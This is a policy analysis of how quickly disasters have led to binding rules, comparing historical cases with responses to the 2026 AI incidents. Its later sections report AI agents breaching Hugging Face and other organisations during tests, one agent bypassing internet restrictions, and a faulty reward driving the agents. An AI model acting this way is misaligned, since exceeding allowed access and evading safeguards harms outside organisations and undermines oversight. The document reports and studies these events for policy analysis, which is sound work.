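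The argument has four steps. A disaster frightens voters, the voters put pressure on politicians, the politicians agree on a rule, and the rule deals with what went wrong. Hinton's prediction covers little more than the first step. If the four steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers), each given the earlier ones, the chance of getting a rule that deals with the problem would be 0.18.

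### What followed four disasters

The table below shows how many years passed between each event and the first lasting legal rule meant to prevent or limit another one. It leaves out emergency orders such as lockdowns, which governments imposed within weeks.

| Event | First response | First binding rule | Years between | Did the rule address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan for international control, 1946; never adopted | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force March 1970 | About 25 | Partly: it limits who may have the bomb, but five states kept theirs |
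| North American blackout, November 1965 | Voluntary reliability council, 1968 | US law of August 2005 | About 40 | Yes, but only after more blackouts |
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Official investigation; voluntary audits of grid operators | The same law; standards enforceable from June 2007 | 2 to the law, 4 to enforcement | Yes: the standards cover trees near power lines |
| COVID-19, an international emergency from January 2020 | Emergency measures; agreement in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty | Amended International Health Regulations, in force September 2025 | Between 5 and 6 | Unclear, because people disagree about the cause |

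Hiroshima made governments take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe place this period between 1944 and 1951. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, but at first it inspected only what states allowed.

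Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. China had also tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty was signed, so the treaty was a response to much more than Hiroshima.

The figure of 25 years depends on which rule one counts. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The act put US nuclear technology under a civilian commission and made it a crime to pass secret information to foreign countries. It did more to protect the American monopoly than to protect anyone from the bomb, but it could reasonably count as an example of a disaster bringing a quick law.

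The 1965 blackout cut power to about 30 million people. Investigators soon traced the first failure to a relay in Ontario set too low for its line's load. A federal agency proposed a reliability law, but Congress did not pass it. Instead, utilities set up a council with voluntary standards. By the late 1990s the council wanted mandatory standards, and in 2000 the Senate passed a bill to create them, but it never became law. After the 2003 blackout, the joint American and Canadian task force made mandatory standards its first recommendation. In 2005, 40 years after the 1965 blackout, Congress included them in a large energy law, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

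After COVID-19, governments found it easier to agree on how to respond to the next pandemic than on how to prevent it. The amended International Health Regulations mainly concern warnings and cooperation. Members of the World Health Organization also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex about sharing pathogen samples, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

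The origin of the COVID-19 virus is still disputed. An animal origin would suggest controls on the wildlife trade, while a laboratory origin would suggest controls on research. In 2024 the White House issued a stricter review policy for risky pathogen research. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump, whose administration blames a laboratory, ordered officials to revise or replace it. He also suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Both the 2024 policy and the funding suspension work mainly through conditions on federal money, so they are weaker than a law covering every laboratory.

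In all four cases, the first steps were voluntary, temporary or unsuccessful. Disagreement about the cause seems to have delayed rules on pathogen research, but agreement about the cause of the 1965 blackout was not enough to produce a law. Congress acted quickly after the 2003 blackout, when the cause was clear, a bill already existed and no foreign government had to consent. Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most.

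### Cases the table leaves out

The table omits Chernobyl itself, which led to a binding rule much faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. Six months later, a treaty took effect that required governments to report such accidents promptly, though it did not address reactor design.

Regulation also came quickly after the thalidomide disaster. Hinton wants an independent authority to approve each AI model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines in the United States. Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* reports that he contrasts this with thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects and left families to seek redress in court. The drug's German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, and Congress strengthened American drug law 11 months later. The best-known change required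 companies to prove that a drug works, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill before the scandal, and public alarm helped him pass it.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 also led to binding rules fairly quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed, so it could issue new emergency planning requirements 17 months later without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.

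The median delay in the table is about 15 years, using the date of the law for the 2003 blackout. Adding these three cases lowers it to 2 years. Adding car seatbelts could raise it again. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, notes that thousands of people died before seatbelts became mandatory in the 1960s, and argues against waiting for a calamity before regulating AI. The cases are not a random sample, and the two blackouts share a law, so neither median is a reliable forecast.

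In each of the fast cases, either a regulator already had the power to act or someone had already done much of the drafting. Even the Chernobyl treaty built on guidelines from 1985. This preparation may explain the speed, but the hypothesis comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on others.

New regulation recently followed a scandal over AI chips. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that American officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Megaspeed had already been accused of helping restricted AI chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department, which already controlled exports, issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in other countries. If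 officials had started writing the rule before the scandal, as they may have, the 18-day gap overstates how fast they reacted.

### The incidents of 2026 and the responses

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack that breached Hugging Face's systems, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and AISI had noticed the incident in its own testing two days earlier. None of these incidents is reported to have killed anyone or cut off essential services. The responses are therefore weak evidence of what governments would do after a disaster, but they show which measures came first.

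| Response | Binding? | Did the incidents prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in some training and testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July | Not passed | Probably |
| World leaders' call for control of advanced AI, 21 September | No | Partly |
| White House accord with six technology companies, 29 September | No | Probably in part |
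| Federal Trade Commission investigation, confirmed on 30 September | It can use existing law | No, it began earlier |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, 9 November | No | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | No, it grew out of a June draft |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | No, it was already law |

The companies' own changes are the clearest responses to the incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, then paused a wider range of work in September after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions. Clubic reports that OpenAI also decided to train its models without internet access. These measures took effect faster than any law could, but the company can reverse them.

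The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is harder to classify. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack. New York's and California's laws on advanced AI were not responses to the incidents, since both predate them.

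The White House accord relies on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors, a deadline that puts pressure on developers but does not make the accord legally binding.

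The international responses are also voluntary. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites AI systems that got round testing safeguards. Its main requests, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, are mandatory testing, shared standards, reporting of serious incidents and possibly a new institution under the United Nations. It launched with 22 signatories, which did not include the United States or China, and Clubic counted 33 countries in November. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris call, promising among other things to allow some independent testing. The United States and China stayed out, as did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un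 pacto global* notes that the agreement has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and gives no international authority the power to stop a model.

### Would the proposed laws have covered the July attack?

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that these incidents must occur outside "structured testing" and that the bill covers only systems offered to others. The July attack began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to a repeat of the event that seems to have prompted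 it.

Two proposals from early December would do more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the FRONTIER Act and finds that all three would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released a model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, so it comes closest to covering what happened in July. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time still held, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would double almost four times in that period.

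None of the three had passed by 4 December, although Republicans and Democrats both wanted action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues put their Senate majority at 56 to 44. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto by Trump.

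Public concern about AI may also produce laws that do not address the risk of an AI disaster. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll did not ask about the two separately. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with how data centres raise electricity costs. Such laws may be worth having, but they would not stop an AI agent from attacking another company.

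People also disagree about what caused the July attack and how to respond. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the agents "rogue" because they were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, with a faulty reward. She added that few people understand the limits of test environments, and her explanation suggests a need for safer tests. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. David Krueger, who founded a group that wants to end the race to build AI that replaces people, would stop companies from building some models at all. He said he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk.

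The reported cause of an incident can also change from one outlet to another. Axios wrote that a hacker had allegedly used AI tools to steal data from customers of South Korean banks. Digital Trends, summarising the same story, wrote that "rogue AI agents" had reportedly hit two banks. Readers might want tougher rules on misuse or a kill switch, depending on which account they read.

### Which comparison fits the July attack?

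The 1965 blackout is the closest match so far for predicting how governments will regulate AI. A technical failure led the industry to accept voluntary standards, and Congress considered a law but didn't pass it. The AI accord looks weaker than those standards because AI companies have less reason to care about each other's mistakes. A failure at one utility could black out others on the same grid. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, but a careful company may also lose customers to a careless one.

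The pandemic comparison fits containment better, since a test meant to measure a danger exposed outsiders to it. It also helps explain why people can draw different rules from the same event. But OpenAI published its findings and let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour, whereas the Chinese government has withheld data that might show where COVID-19 came from. The dispute over the July attack is more about how to interpret what happened than about the facts, so further investigation may not settle it.

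Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island fits the July attack because both were warnings that did limited damage outside the organisation responsible. But it doesn't give reason to expect new rules quickly, because the United States already had a nuclear regulator in 1979 and has no equivalent for AI.

The Baruch Plan is the best guide to whether rivals will accept a plan that preserves another country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable situation would look like. Trump's position fits this expectation, since Clubic reports that he categorically rejects a global system of AI oversight and fears that rules would slow the United States in its race with China.

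### What would count for or against the claim?

A federal law passed by July 2028 would be some evidence for the claim if it covered internal tests and its supporters relied on the incidents of 2026 to argue for it. The AI Kill Switch Act in its current form would be weaker evidence, even if Congress passed it quickly, because it leaves out such tests. Restrictions on chip exports would not count, since they respond mainly to competition with China and the Megaspeed scandal. New York's law taking effect in January 2027 would not count either.

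A proper test of the claim that an AI disaster would bring strong regulation requires a larger event. Many of the insiders who spoke to Axios in October 2026 expected one within 6 to 12 months. If an AI system caused a long blackout and the affected countries had adopted only voluntary measures two years later, that would be good evidence against the claim. Good evidence for it would be those countries adopting binding rules much sooner than similar countries that had escaped the damage. If no such event happens, the insiders will have been wrong, but the claim will remain untested.

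Strong rules could also come without a disaster. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits of AI developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun to pass laws. A group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If such efforts succeed before a disaster happens, they will show that strong rules don't require one, though a disaster might also have been enough to bring them.

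Even people who expect a disaster to bring regulation have little reason to wait for one before working on rules. After thalidomide and the 2003 blackout, Congress passed measures that people had been working on for years. The executives in the Axios story seem to be counting on something similar, since much of their planning is to educate members of Congress before a crisis.
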